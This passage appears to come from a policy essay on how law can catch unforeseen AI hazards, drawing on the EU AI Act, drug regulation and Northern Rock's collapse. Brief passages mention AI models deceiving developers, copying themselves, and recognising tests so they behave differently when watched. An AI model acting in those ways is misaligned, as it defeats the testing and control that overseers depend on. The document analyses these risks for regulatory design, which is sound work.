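The sceptic's conclusion is still too strong. Several of the Act's requirements are useful whatever the hazard. High-risk systems must keep logs and allow human oversight. If the recruitment agent began sending applicants' details to an outside website, the logs would help investigators find out what had happened, and a supervisor could switch the agent off. Both safeguards would work even if nobody had foreseen the fault. A CE mark is therefore some evidence that a company can notice and correct a problem, though it is little evidence that the problem does not exist.

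The quality of that evidence depends on who collected it. Jacobs and colleagues argue that examining an AI system once is inconclusive if the system keeps learning or if nobody can fully explain its behaviour. An assessor also needs to know how the company deals with unexpected events and whether it follows its own procedures over time. A notified body checks both. Under internal control, the company examines its own quality management system once, with no equivalent of the notified body's continuing surveillance. The recruitment agent therefore doesn't get that surveillance, which would be the most useful part of the process against a hazard nobody had listed.

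The Digital Omnibus improved conformity assessment for AI in products. Under the original Act, some product assessments covered the AI system but not the company's quality management. Before legislators agreed on the final text, Jacobs and colleagues warned that the Commission's proposal would create the opposite gap by sometimes letting assessors approve a company's procedures without examining the system. The adopted version requires assessment of both the system and the company's quality management. Recruitment and the other areas that use internal control still do not require assessment by an outside body.

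The law does not treat a CE mark as proof of safety. Article 82 of the EU AI Act allows authorities to demand action on a system that meets every requirement but still presents a risk. Jacobs and colleagues add that the mark gives no protection against product liability, so a company that meets only the formal requirements may still have to pay for harm its product causes.

### Agents without a narrow purpose

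Article 9 works best when a system has a specific job. The company that sells the recruitment agent can ask what might go wrong when an employer draws up a shortlist, and design tests for those problems. The company might instead sell a general office agent that can screen CVs, pay invoices, write software and answer customers' questions.

If the provider describes the purpose broadly, it has to foresee the risks of every job the agent might do. Its tests must use thresholds that are "appropriate to the intended purpose", but an acceptable gap between the shortlisting rates of men and women doesn't help the provider decide how often the agent can be allowed to pay the wrong supplier. Each new use requires more tests, and the provider will miss some uses.

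A provider is more likely to describe the agent's purpose narrowly and tell customers not to use it for anything high-risk. If an employer uses it for recruitment anyway, the employer can legally become the provider and take on the duty to assess the agent. Normally the original provider would have to supply documentation, technical access and information about known failures. Under the amended Act, it doesn't have to do so if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn the agent into a high-risk system. The assessment then falls to an employer who may know very little about how the agent works. The developer of the model inside the agent may have separate duties under the Act's chapter on general-purpose models.

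Nannini and colleagues suggest that providers of agents begin with an inventory of every action the agent can take in the outside world, along with the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. This inventory is a better guide to unlisted hazards than the agent's intended purpose, because it starts from what the agent can do. An agent that can send email can leak personal data, whatever its intended purpose. The inventory would be short for the recruitment agent but nearly endless for an agent that writes and runs its own code.

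Officials have been slow to explain how the Act applies to agents. The original Act does not define "agent", and Nannini and colleagues found that by early 2026 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that helps enforce the Act, had published no specific guidance on agents. The Omnibus does mention them, in a new annex of codes that record which kinds of system each notified body is competent to assess. The last code covers "other emerging AI technologies not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". This catch-all provides a category for systems of an unforeseen type, but it does not specify what the assessor should look for.

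### Four ways to extend the law

Annex III lists uses, so an official could add "choosing tenants" to it but not "deception", which a system might do in any job. The Act provides four main ways to respond to a new danger, and they differ in what they can add.

| Route | What it can add | Who decides | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act under Article 7 | A high-risk use within the eight existing areas | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Three months for objections, which Parliament or the Council can extend by three |
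| New area in Annex III | A high-risk use outside the existing areas | Parliament and the Council | Commission review due by 2 August 2028, then every four years |
| Amendment of Article 5 | A prohibited practice | Parliament and the Council | Commission review every year, then ordinary legislation |
| New or revised standard | Procedures and tests for existing requirements | Standards bodies, with citation by the EU | No fixed timetable |

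A delegated act is a measure the Commission can adopt by itself under powers the legislature has given it. Article 7 allows the Commission to add a use to Annex III if the use falls within one of the eight areas and poses at least as great a risk as the uses already there. The Commission must consider, among other things, how autonomously the system acts, whether people can reverse its decisions, and whether it has already caused harm or "significant concerns". The Commission could therefore use this power before anyone is harmed, if the concerns are well documented.

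Article 7 applies only from 2 December 2027 because it belongs to the part of the Act that the Omnibus postponed. The Commission could not use it to address replication or deception directly, but could use it to classify another kind of workplace agent as high-risk. The provider would then have to consider both hazards under Article 9 if they were reasonably foreseeable.

Article 112 requires the European Commission to consider once a year whether Annex III or the list of prohibited practices needs to change. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the Commission published its first review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), almost 22 months later, on 20 May 2026. The review relied partly on consultations held with member states about a year earlier.

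Most member states at those meetings saw no need to change the prohibitions. They pointed out that the prohibitions had applied only since February 2025, that nobody could yet enforce them, and that there was little experience to learn from. These points were reasonable when judging whether the existing prohibitions worked, but they did little to show what the prohibitions had missed, because experience of enforcing a list reveals little about dangers outside it.

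One member state proposed adding a ban on AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware to the list in Article 5. The Commission thought that other EU laws probably covered the risk well enough and marked the idea for further monitoring. Its method for reviewing Article 5 requires both a harmful practice that the list does not cover and a gap that remains after other EU laws are considered. The Commission also consulted the public and examined databases of AI incidents. These databases are good evidence of past harms, but they cannot include a hazard that has not yet caused an incident.

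### How long the nudification ban took

A "nudification" application turns an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic naked image of them. The AI Act's original prohibitions did not expressly cover such applications. When the Commission consulted member states about the list of prohibitions in May 2025, most were content to leave it unchanged.

The public scandal came at the turn of 2026, when people used Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to make sexualised images of real women and children. Legislators already had a suitable bill, the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission had proposed on 19 November 2025 to simplify the AI Act. Parliament and the Council used it to add the ban. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council approved the text on 29 June. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, but the ban has applied only since 2 December.

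The ban was signed into law about six months after the scandal, and companies had to obey it about eleven months after the scandal. Leading AI developers release new models every few months. A developer that releases one every three months would release two in the time it took to pass the ban and three before companies had to obey it. A hazard that first appears in one model could therefore be present in several more before a law against it applies.

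This was fast for EU legislation, and the circumstances were unusually favourable. The victims were identifiable people who could complain, the images were easy to recognise, and existing EU laws already dealt with child sexual abuse and violence against women. Without the Omnibus, the Commission would have had to propose a separate bill. When a model deceives its developers, there may be no victim who knows about it and no image for a journalist to publish.

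The harm caused by the delay also depends on the hazard. A ban that arrives eleven months late is too late for the people whose pictures users have already altered, but it can still protect others. If an AI system had spread copies of itself across the internet for eleven months, a ban on selling it would do little to remove those copies.

The ban's wording is more encouraging than its timing. The European Union prohibited the sale of systems intended to make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It also prohibited the sale of any system whose capabilities make such images "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", unless the provider has adequate safeguards and corrects misuse that it observes or others report. A parallel prohibition covers child sexual abuse material. A provider can therefore break the law by selling a general-purpose image generator that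 it never intended for this use. This avoids the difficulty that intended purpose creates for office agents.

The regulation does not prescribe particular safeguards. Its preamble gives examples, such as training a model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. It treats preventive measures as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably reduce the likelihood of such images. The legislature named a specific hazard but set only a general standard for precautions, so providers must improve their safeguards as the technology improves.

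Legislators could write a similar ban for replication, prohibiting the sale of a system whose capabilities make self-copying a foreseeable and reproducible outcome unless the provider has adequate safeguards. Enforcement would be much harder because there is still no agreed test for replication, whereas an official can try an image generator and see whether it undresses somebody.

### Why the high-risk duties are late

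The nudification ban is a flattering measure of the Act's speed, because it did not have to wait for a technical standard. The duties for high-risk systems did. In its proposal of November 2025, the European Commission still gave their original starting dates as 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The Omnibus moved them as follows:

- For the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, the duties start on 2 December 2027, 16 months late.
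- For AI in products such as lifts and medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028, a year late.

The European Union explained in the preamble that standards, other guidance and the national authorities responsible for the Act were all behind schedule. Keeping the original dates would have made compliance much more expensive. By early 2026 only the standard on quality management had completed its public enquiry, when outsiders can comment on a draft. The other main standards, including those on risk management and cybersecurity, were still working drafts. Nannini and colleagues report that the standards bodies aimed to finish by the last quarter of 2026, and had agreed to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a successful enquiry vote.

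The Commission had proposed that the duties for Annex III begin six months after it confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027. Parliament and the Council instead made 2 December 2027 the fixed start date. This gave companies certainty, but the duties will not start earlier even if the standards are ready long before then.

Legislators could have kept the original dates and let companies interpret the broad requirements themselves, as supporters of principles recommend, but they chose to wait for the detail. This is understandable for biased recruitment software, which people have studied for years and for which good tests are possible. It is a less reassuring precedent for hazards that appear suddenly. Biased hiring was already a known problem when the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and providers of recruitment systems will not have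 to meet the Act's requirements until more than six years after that proposal.

Older systems will have even longer to comply. If a company has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin, it can keep selling the same type and model without a conformity assessment until it significantly changes the design. An AI recruitment agent that first goes on sale in November 2027 could still be on the market years later without a CE mark under the Act.

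## What medicines show about proof of safety before sale

The company that sells the recruitment agent decides whether its own tests are good enough. A company with a new medicine has to persuade a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or the European Medicines Agency (EMA), before it can sell the medicine. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this approval regulation. The regulator requires a firm to test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead.

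Requiring approval before sale shifts the burden of proof to the applicant. An official enforcing a list of forbidden dangers has to show that a product has one of them, but an official deciding on an application can refuse it because the evidence is thin, without knowing what might go wrong. In principle, approval can therefore stop a hazard that no law names.

Requiring proof of safety before sale also gives companies a reason to investigate. Carpenter and Ezell note that the regulator probably demands more evidence than the company would have wanted, so the company runs more tests. Drug companies also earn most from their newest products, and they need the regulator's good opinion for the next application. Meyers West and Kak (2024), in *Lessons from the FDA for AI*, argue that AI companies lack this motive because rich technology firms treat fines as a routine annual expense.

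### From misbranding to approval

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, which patients had safely taken as tablets and powder for streptococcal infections. Its chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance. The law did not require a toxicity test, and Massengill sent out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide" without one, according to Ballentine (1981) in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*. The elixir killed 105 people, according to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug*. Many of them were children with sore throats.

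Selling a poisonous medicine was legal. The FDA could seize Massengill's only because the word "elixir" implied an alcoholic solution and the product contained no alcohol. If the company had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no power to recover it. Almost all of the FDA's 239 field inspectors and chemists searched for the bottles. They and local officials recovered just over 234 of the 240 gallons, and patients had drunk the rest.

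Medical journals had already reported that diethylene glycol could damage the kidneys, and Ballentine notes that a few simple animal tests would have revealed the danger. In the European Environment Agency's terms, this was institutional ignorance. A duty to prove safety is a good remedy because it makes the company read the journals and run the tests. Congress created that duty the following year in the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required manufacturers to prove to the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it, according to *Part II*, a chapter of the agency's official history.

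Thalidomide was a harder case. In 1960 the FDA gave a new medical officer, Frances Kelsey, an application to sell this sedative, which was already available in dozens of countries. FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* recounts that she refused to approve it because the evidence was inadequate, and kept refusing while the company sent more material and pressed her. About a year later, researchers in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, eventually found in thousands of babies. Kelsey did not need to predict the birth defects to keep the drug off the American market, because the company had failed to show that it was safe.

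The FDA's refusal to approve thalidomide is probably the best example of an approval requirement stopping a hazard that no law named, but it depended heavily on one official, Frances Kelsey. Under the 1938 Act, a company could sell a drug if the FDA did not act within 60 days, so a less stubborn reviewer could have let thalidomide through by doing nothing. Kelsey might also have had no grounds for refusal if the company had submitted careful trials that happened to include no pregnant women. Her refusal did not protect everyone, because the company had already distributed thalidomide to 1,200 American doctors without the FDA's knowledge. The FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* links the drug to 17 births of deformed babies in the United States.

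The 1962 amendments removed the 60-day default, so no company could sell a new drug until the FDA had approved it. Manufacturers also had to prove through well-controlled clinical studies that their drugs worked, and to report serious side effects after sale. The FDA gained the power to set manufacturing standards and had to inspect factories regularly.

### What a trial can and cannot catch

A safety study observes a whole living body, so it can reveal a harm nobody predicted. If a rat's kidneys fail, the researchers know something is wrong even if they don't know how the drug caused it. A chemical test for one listed poison does not detect others.

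Trials are much weaker against rare harms. If a drug harms each patient with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* patients in a trial escape unharmed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives, approximately,

p = 3/n

If none of the 3,000 people in a trial suffers a particular injury, the trial rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only risks above about 1 in 1,000. If a million people then took the drug, it could still injure nearly a thousand of them. A trial also reveals little about harm to anyone or anything outside it. For example, a study of people using spray cans would not have shown that CFCs damaged the ozone layer.

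### Two contaminants that passed the tests

After approval, manufacturers check each batch of a medicine against a specification, a list of required properties and limits on impurities. These checks again depend on somebody having named the hazard, and twice this century a contaminant got past them.

Heparin is a blood thinner made from pig intestines, and hospitals use it in dialysis and heart surgery. The standard potency test measured how well a batch slowed clotting. In 2007 and 2008, some batches contained oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, a chemically altered substance that can be made from animal cartilage. Someone in the Chinese supply chain had apparently added it to save money. It slowed clotting enough for the contaminated batches to pass the potency test, and the routine purity tests were not designed to detect it.

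The problem came to light when some patients had severe allergic-type reactions or sudden falls in blood pressure within minutes of an injection. In January 2008 a children's hospital in St. Louis reported a cluster among its dialysis patients, and investigators soon counted 152 reactions in 113 patients across 13 states. The FDA eventually received reports of 81 deaths after such reactions, though many of the patients were already seriously ill and the agency could not show that the contaminant had caused every death.

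Chemists identified the contaminant in heparin with two methods. Nuclear magnetic resonance produces a spectrum of everything present in significant amounts, and the other method separates molecules by charge and size. American authorities added both to the official tests for heparin in 2008 and replaced the old clotting test the following year.

Patients had no such warning of the contaminant in valsartan, a common blood pressure drug. In November 2011 Zhejiang Huahai, a Chinese company that makes the active ingredient, approved a change in its process, including a new solvent, to increase yield and lower costs. According to EMA's *Nitrosamine impurities in human medicines* (2025), manufacturers used sodium nitrite to destroy a leftover reagent in the presence of a solvent that could break down into dimethylamine. This produced N-nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA), a probable human carcinogen.

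In August 2018, senior FDA officials Gottlieb and Woodcock explained in *FDA Releases Statement on Valsartan Investigation* why nobody had noticed the impurity NDMA in valsartan. They wrote that companies choose impurity tests by working out which impurities their process might create. Nobody had expected NDMA at these levels, so manufacturers did not test for it, and inspectors had no test records that could have revealed it. The company's risk assessment, its laboratory and the government's inspection all depended on the same guess about what might go wrong, so they were not three separate protections.

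FDA's *Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical* (2018), a warning letter to the company, dates the discovery of the contaminant to a customer's complaint on 6 June 2018. The customer had been testing for leftover solvents with chromatography, which separates a sample into its components and shows each as a peak on a chart, and had found a peak it could not identify. Huahai, however, says in *Update on Valsartan API* (2018) that it discovered the impurity itself while reviewing its manufacturing processes.

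Huahai argued that its product had met every approved specification. It also told the FDA that predicting NDMA would have required going beyond current industry practice. The FDA replied that common industry practice may fall short of what the law requires. Citeline's *US FDA Warning Letter Hits Huahai For Failure To Prevent Valsartan Contamination* points out that this reply was hard to reconcile with the earlier statement by the agency's own leaders.

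The FDA's stronger complaint was that Huahai had previously seen an unidentified peak on its charts, in the area where NDMA would appear, and had dismissed it as noise. Charts from batches made with the new process in 2012 also showed at least one such peak, so the evidence had been in the company's files for about six years. A company can investigate an unexplained peak without having predicted NDMA.

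### How many people valsartan harmed

Nobody knows how many people took contaminated valsartan. *Toxin at heart of drug recall shows holes in medical safety net* (Harney and Hirschler, 2018) reported that companies had sold 10 billion pills containing valsartan worldwide in the previous year, only some of which were affected. The recall affected about 40 per cent of valsartan patients in Germany, according to *Hypertension trials update*. FDA's *Statement on the agency's ongoing efforts to resolve safety issue* says the agency could not produce an exact number for the United States, partly because prescription bottles did not always identify the batch.

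*Estimated Cancer Risks Associated with Nitrosamine Contamination in Commonly Used Medications* reports that the worst tablet contained 20.19 micrograms of NDMA, about 210 times the acceptable daily intake of 0.096 micrograms. The FDA estimated that if 8,000 people took the highest dose of affected valsartan every day for four years, one of them might develop cancer as a result. The EMA's worst case was 22 extra liver cancers among 100,000 people after six years. The FDA's estimate is roughly the same, at about 19 per 100,000 over six years if the risk rises in proportion to time. Most patients had much less exposure than these estimates assume.

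These cancers would be almost impossible to find by watching patients. *Risk assessment of N‐nitrosamines in food* summarises a study by Pottegård and colleagues, who followed 5,150 Danish valsartan users for a median of 4.6 years. They found no association between contaminated products and cancer overall (risk ratio 1.09, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.85 to 1.41). But even if all 5,150 had taken the most contaminated tablets for six years, the EMA's estimate implies only about one extra cancer over their lifetimes. The study, which recorded 302 cancers, was far too small to detect an increase that small.

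### One discovery led to others

The FDA developed and published a test for NDMA and began checking every drug in valsartan's class. In Europe, the EMA recommended a limit of 0.3 parts per million of NDMA in valsartan, with corresponding limits for four related drugs. Testers then found other nitrosamines, the chemical family that includes NDMA, in several of these drugs.

In September 2019 European authorities asked companies to review all human medicines with chemically synthesised ingredients. Companies had to assess the risk of nitrosamines in each product, test the products at risk and correct any problem. Sensitive tests were hard to develop, so the authorities extended the final deadline to October 2023, more than five years after the discovery. By then the EU had suspended ranitidine, a drug that seems to form NDMA as it ages.

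Regulators also made rules for nitrosamines nobody had studied. The EMA describes a default limit of 18 nanograms a day for any nitrosamine without its own toxicity data, and a later system that assigns such chemicals to one of five potency levels based on their structure. Once regulators understood why one chemical was dangerous, they could usefully extend their list by setting limits for similar chemicals before anyone found them in a medicine. This would not have helped with heparin, whose contaminant belonged to a different chemical family.

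### Watching a product after sale

Because trials miss rare harms and specifications miss unexpected ones, regulators keep watching medicines after approval, a practice called post-market surveillance. Doctors, patients and companies report suspected side effects, known as adverse events, and officials look for patterns. The regulator can then demand a new warning, require further studies or take the product off the market.

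Reports worked well for heparin because the reactions were sudden, unusual and close together. They worked badly for Vioxx, a painkiller that the FDA approved in 1999 and millions of people took for arthritis. Vioxx increased the risk of heart attacks, but heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so a doctor who saw one had little reason to blame the drug.

A large trial published in 2000 found about four times as many heart attacks among patients on Vioxx as among those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck, the manufacturer of Vioxx, suggested that naproxen had protected the heart. The company and the FDA did not agree on a stronger warning until 2002. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after a trial comparing it with a placebo found roughly twice the risk of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues later estimated that Vioxx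 had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

Here the hazard had a name and researchers knew how to measure it, yet detection still took five years. A comparison with similar people who were not taking the drug finally settled the matter, and even many individual reports could not have provided that comparison.

In 2007 Congress gave the FDA power to order safety studies and label changes after approval, but companies can easily neglect studies they promise to do later. Carpenter and Ezell cite research on drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

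Withdrawing a medicine can also do harm. Gottlieb and Woodcock feared that patients who heard about the valsartan recalls would abruptly stop taking the drug and suffer strokes, so the FDA also published lists of unaffected products.

### What carries over to AI

The burden of proof could apply to AI much as it does to medicines. A regulator with a veto could refuse a model because the developer had not tested it seriously for deception or could not explain a strange result.

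But Kelsey could recognise an inadequate study because pharmacologists broadly agreed on what an adequate one looked like. No such agreement exists on tests for autonomous replication. A regulator might have to refuse every capable model if it demanded convincing proof that a model could not replicate, but might approve a dangerous one if it accepted the best available test.

Surveillance also carries over to AI, and some versions of AI incident reporting already borrow from it. A model that runs on its developer's servers is easier to monitor and withdraw than a medicine. The developer can record how people use it and withdraw it everywhere within hours, whereas the FDA's inspectors had to search for bottles of elixir one at a time. But once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, and no recall will retrieve every copy. Withdrawing a model that runs on the developer's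 servers may also disrupt hospitals and businesses that have come to depend on it.

Other parts of drug regulation depend on features of medicines that AI lacks. A drug is a particular molecule, and evidence from one patient usually bears on the next because both took the same thing. Developers and customers can alter a model by training it further, or connect it to software that lets it do more. Carpenter and Ezell ask how large a change has to be before the result counts as a new product. This problem arises even for molecules, since a new solvent was enough to make valsartan, an approved medicine, unsafe. The FDA reviews more than 5,000 requests a year for changes affecting drug quality. An AI regulator would face changes that are easier to make, often by companies it doesn't know about.

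Drug trials also have endpoints, which are outcomes that researchers agree in advance to measure, such as death or tumour size. AI researchers have no comparable measure of how close a model is to causing a catastrophe. They rely partly on red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but Carpenter and Ezell note that testers tend to study the scenarios they have already imagined.

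Trials can miss rare failures in AI models, as they can miss rare harms from medicines. Suppose a model completes 10,000 test conversations without a particular failure. By the 3/n formula, the failure could still occur in up to 3 of every 10,000 conversations, or 30,000 times a day for a service that handles 100 million conversations daily. This estimate also assumes that the model behaves the same way in use as in tests, which is a weaker assumption for AI models than for medicines because some models can recognise when they are being tested.

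A medicine mostly endangers the people who take it. Researchers can give it to a few volunteers first, then to hundreds of patients, and stop if something goes wrong. Developers can release a model in stages too, but this helps only if early harms are small and visible. A single user who builds a weapon with the model's help, or a single copy that spreads, could harm people who have never used the model.

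Approval at the point of sale would also come too late for some AI risks. A failed drug on a laboratory shelf poses little threat, but thieves could steal the weights of an unreleased model, and a model that can copy itself might spread during testing. Carpenter and Ezell therefore raise the possibility of requiring approval earlier, for example before a large training run. Regulators may be able to detect such runs because they need so much computing power, but more efficient training methods would make them easier to hide, and a developer could move to a country with laxer rules.

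### Whether AI should have its own FDA

Carpenter, who has written a history of the FDA, is cautious about copying the agency's approach for AI. He and Ezell conclude that the greatest obstacles are the difficulty of enforcing tests and restrictions on developers and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. They do not think these obstacles are permanent. The 1906 food and drugs law let the American government inspect and remove ordinary medicines already on the market, but not block them before sale. Approval before sale developed over decades, together with pharmacology and statistics.

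*Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable and calls for "earnest consideration" of approval for frontier AI, but also sets out preparations governments should make first. Approval could also produce the missing science. The AI Now Institute (2024) regards the FDA model as a lesson in designing regulation to generate information as well as safe products. This is plausible, given how much drug testing expanded once companies could not sell without it. The institute also points out that nobody agrees on what effectiveness means for AI. The FDA can accept a dangerous cancer drug because it treats a deadly disease, but a general-purpose model has no single benefit to weigh against its risks.

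Opponents worry about giving officials any veto. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, argues that an FDA for AI would probably lead to capture by industry, political favouritism and legal uncertainty. Events in 2026 gave these fears some support. The White House had set up an officially voluntary evaluation process, but when Anthropic expanded access to its Fable and Mythos models, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them, even those living in the United States. Anthropic found this so complicated to enforce that it shut the models down, and Fable returned weeks later with new restrictions. Londoño complains that nobody knows what made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough.

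Londoño considers this worse than a formal system like the FDA's, which at least has to follow an established process to reach technical decisions. A statute could remove much of the secrecy by requiring the agency to publish its reasons and allow appeals. It could also require the agency to publish a standard for what counts as safe enough, but the agency would still need a scientific basis for that standard.

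Governments could begin with lighter duties to test and report, and add a veto once they know what evidence to ask for. Carpenter and Ezell favour learning from experience this way, but they admit a serious drawback. The United States strengthened its drug law after the elixir and again after thalidomide, and it recovered from both. An AI catastrophe severe enough to prompt a similar law might be hard to recover from.

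## What finance shows about principles and internal models

Overseeing an AI developer is more like supervising a bank than regulating drugs. Drug regulators mostly judge one product at a time, while a bank regulator supervises a whole company, whose business can change greatly between inspections. The best-known example of regulation by principle is the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised British banks until 2013 and had both a famous failure and a substantial success.

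The Financial Services Authority (FSA) had eleven Principles for Businesses, which applied to every firm it regulated. *British Bankers Association v The Financial Services Authority* (Ouseley, 2011), a High Court judgment, quotes several of them. Firms had to act with integrity, use due skill, care and diligence, maintain adequate financial resources, and treat customers fairly. The FSA's handbook added detailed rules and guidance, but said that these did not cover everything the Principles required, and that the Principles were also meant for "new or unforeseen situations". The FSA therefore had written authority to act on hazards that no rule named.

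Industry had wanted this approach. In 1999 the FSA told Parliament that regulators had introduced principles ten years earlier because firms complained about the cost of a long, detailed rulebook. It added that principles could stop firms from exploiting loopholes, but only if someone enforced them effectively.

Before 2007 the FSA supervised banks lightly. According to the legal blog Corporate Law and Governance (2009), the FSA's chairman, Adair Turner, told a parliamentary committee in February 2009 that the FSA had not seen questioning a bank's strategy as part of its role, and that politicians had pressed it to be less intrusive. In retrospect, Turner thought this philosophy was wrong.

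### How Northern Rock met its capital requirement and failed

Northern Rock was a mortgage bank from the north-east of England. After it became a listed company in 1997, its assets grew by about 23 per cent a year. Shin (2009), in *Reflections on Northern Rock*, shows how its finances changed:

| | June 1998 | June 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Total assets | £17.4 billion | £113.5 billion |
| Retail deposits | £10.4 billion | £24 billion |
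| Retail deposits as a share of liabilities | 60% | 23% |
| Assets divided by common equity | 22.8 | 58.2 |

Deposits from the public funded only about a seventh of the growth. Most of the rest came from professional investors, partly through long-term bonds and partly through loans that the bank had to keep renewing. Common equity, the ordinary shareholders' stake, was just under £2 billion in 2007. A 1.7 per cent fall in the value of the bank's assets would have eliminated it.

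Regulators did not look at the bank's finances this way. Under the international Basel rules, a bank needed capital of at least 8 per cent of its assets after adjusting them for risk:

required capital = 8% × risk weight × assets

Capital is funding, mainly from shareholders, that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The first Basel agreement, in 1988, gave ordinary home mortgages a risk weight of 50 per cent, so £100 of mortgages required £4 of capital. The second agreement, Basel II, let banks calculate risk weights with regulator-approved internal models, which are banks' own statistical methods for estimating how many borrowers will default. If an internal model gave a risk weight of 15 per cent, the same £100 of mortgages required only £1.20.

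The FSA approved Northern Rock's use of Basel II on 29 June 2007, according to the bank's half-year results, quoted in the blog post *Northern Rock interesting angle* (Not a Sheep Maybe a Goat, 2007). The bank's required capital fell. In the same results, published on 25 July, it raised its dividend by 30 per cent. It also planned to buy back shares.

The internal models may have assessed the mortgages accurately. Northern Rock had almost no subprime loans (loans to borrowers with poor credit), and Shin finds no outward sign that the quality of its lending was deteriorating seriously. But the capital formula, which measured the danger that homeowners would stop repaying the bank, left out the danger that investors would stop lending to it.

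On 9 August the French bank BNP Paribas closed three funds that held American subprime mortgages, and short-term lending between financial institutions nearly stopped. Northern Rock told the FSA on 13 August that it was having trouble raising money. For a month the FSA and the Bank of England tried to resolve the problem privately, partly by looking for a buyer. According to the Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report* (2008), the BBC revealed the bank's request for emergency support on the evening of 13 September, and long queues formed outside its branches the next day. This was Britain's first bank run since 1866.

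The people in the queues were behaving sensibly, because deposit insurance covered the first £2,000 in full but only 90 per cent of the next £33,000, so someone with £35,000 in the bank could lose £3,300. But professional lenders had done the damage earlier. Between June and December, the bank's short- and medium-term wholesale funding fell by about £15 billion and its retail deposits by about £14 billion. The Bank of England's loan reached £28.5 billion, and the government nationalised Northern Rock in February 2008.

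After the run, MPs called on the bank to abandon the dividend, which Property Week put at £60 million. The dividend shows how safe the directors thought the bank was two weeks before its funding dried up, though the sum was tiny beside the emergency loan and withholding it would not have saved the bank.

### Whether the principles or the supervisors failed

Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, told MPs that the combination of frozen lending markets and a leak about the emergency loan was unprecedented and that nobody could have foreseen it (Accountancy Age, *FSA bosses grilled over Northern Rock*). This is a reasonable defence for failing to predict the cause, but a supervisor did not need to know anything about American mortgages to ask how long Northern Rock would last if investors stopped lending to it.

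The weakness was also public. In July 2007, The Irish Times' *Northern Rock ups dividend 30%* reported that the bank raised over 70 per cent of its funding from wholesale markets, which made it more sensitive to those markets than its rivals were. Anyone who read the business pages could have identified the hazard, so this was at most institutional ignorance.

*The blame game* (Moore, 2008) reports that the FSA's internal auditors found its supervisors had held eight meetings with Northern Rock between January 2005 and August 2007, none of them in 2005. The supervisors had no programme for reducing the bank's risks, and the FSA did not require them to analyse the bank's finances. The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008) adds that about 18 months before the run, an FSA panel had lengthened the interval between major reviews of the bank from two years to three. Only three of the FSA's more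 than 2,000 staff worked on Northern Rock permanently, though Sants said that other teams visited regularly.

In its March 2008 response to the audit, *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern*, the FSA acknowledged that its supervision of Northern Rock had been below an acceptable standard, but said it was impossible to judge whether better supervision would have changed the outcome. Its board continued to support "more principles-based regulation" and repeated that firms' directors carried the primary responsibility. The Treasury Committee also put most of the blame on the bank's directors, for "a reckless business model", but concluded that the FSA had "systematically failed in its regulatory duty".

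Most of this was a failure of supervision. The duty to maintain adequate financial resources plainly covered a bank that might be unable to renew its borrowing. But supervisors went a year without meeting the bank, so they could not apply that duty or any other that required judgment.

But relying on principles probably made matters worse. An official who wanted Northern Rock to shrink would have had to tell a profitable and popular bank that its resources were not "adequate", while the bank pointed to its capital ratio. Black's warning that regulators may settle into narrow interpretations when politicians do not support them fits this case. A fixed limit on short-term borrowing would have been easier to enforce.

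The capital rules were also at fault, and they failed outside Britain too. Morris and Shin (2008) point out in *Financial Regulation in a System Context* that the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008 even though it met the letter of its capital requirements. The FSA's Principles cannot explain that collapse, because Bear Stearns was based in New York.

The FSA's *The Turner Review* (2009) proposed changes to both supervision and rules. Supervisors would have more staff for large banks and would concentrate on "business models, strategies, risks and outcomes", where previously they had looked mainly at systems and processes. The same distinction matters for AI, because an official who checks only that a developer has followed its own safety document is examining a process and may learn little about how much damage the developer's models could do.

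### How principles caught the sale of useless insurance

Payment protection insurance (PPI) covered a borrower's loan repayments if, for example, the borrower could not work. Banks profited from selling it alongside loans. When the FSA began regulating insurance sales in January 2005, it wrote specific rules for them. For instance, sellers had to give customers a written summary of the policy and tell them it was important to read it.

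None of the specific rules expressly prohibited selling a policy to somebody the seller knew could never claim on it. If the seller gave no advice, none prevented a sale in which the premium and interest added to the loan exceeded the most the policy could pay out.

Refunds were a common source of complaints. Suppose a customer took out a five-year loan and borrowed another £2,000 to pay for the insurance in a single premium. If the customer repaid the loan after one year, a proportionate refund would be £1,600, but many policies refunded less. The written summary might mention this, but the salesperson might have described only the benefits.

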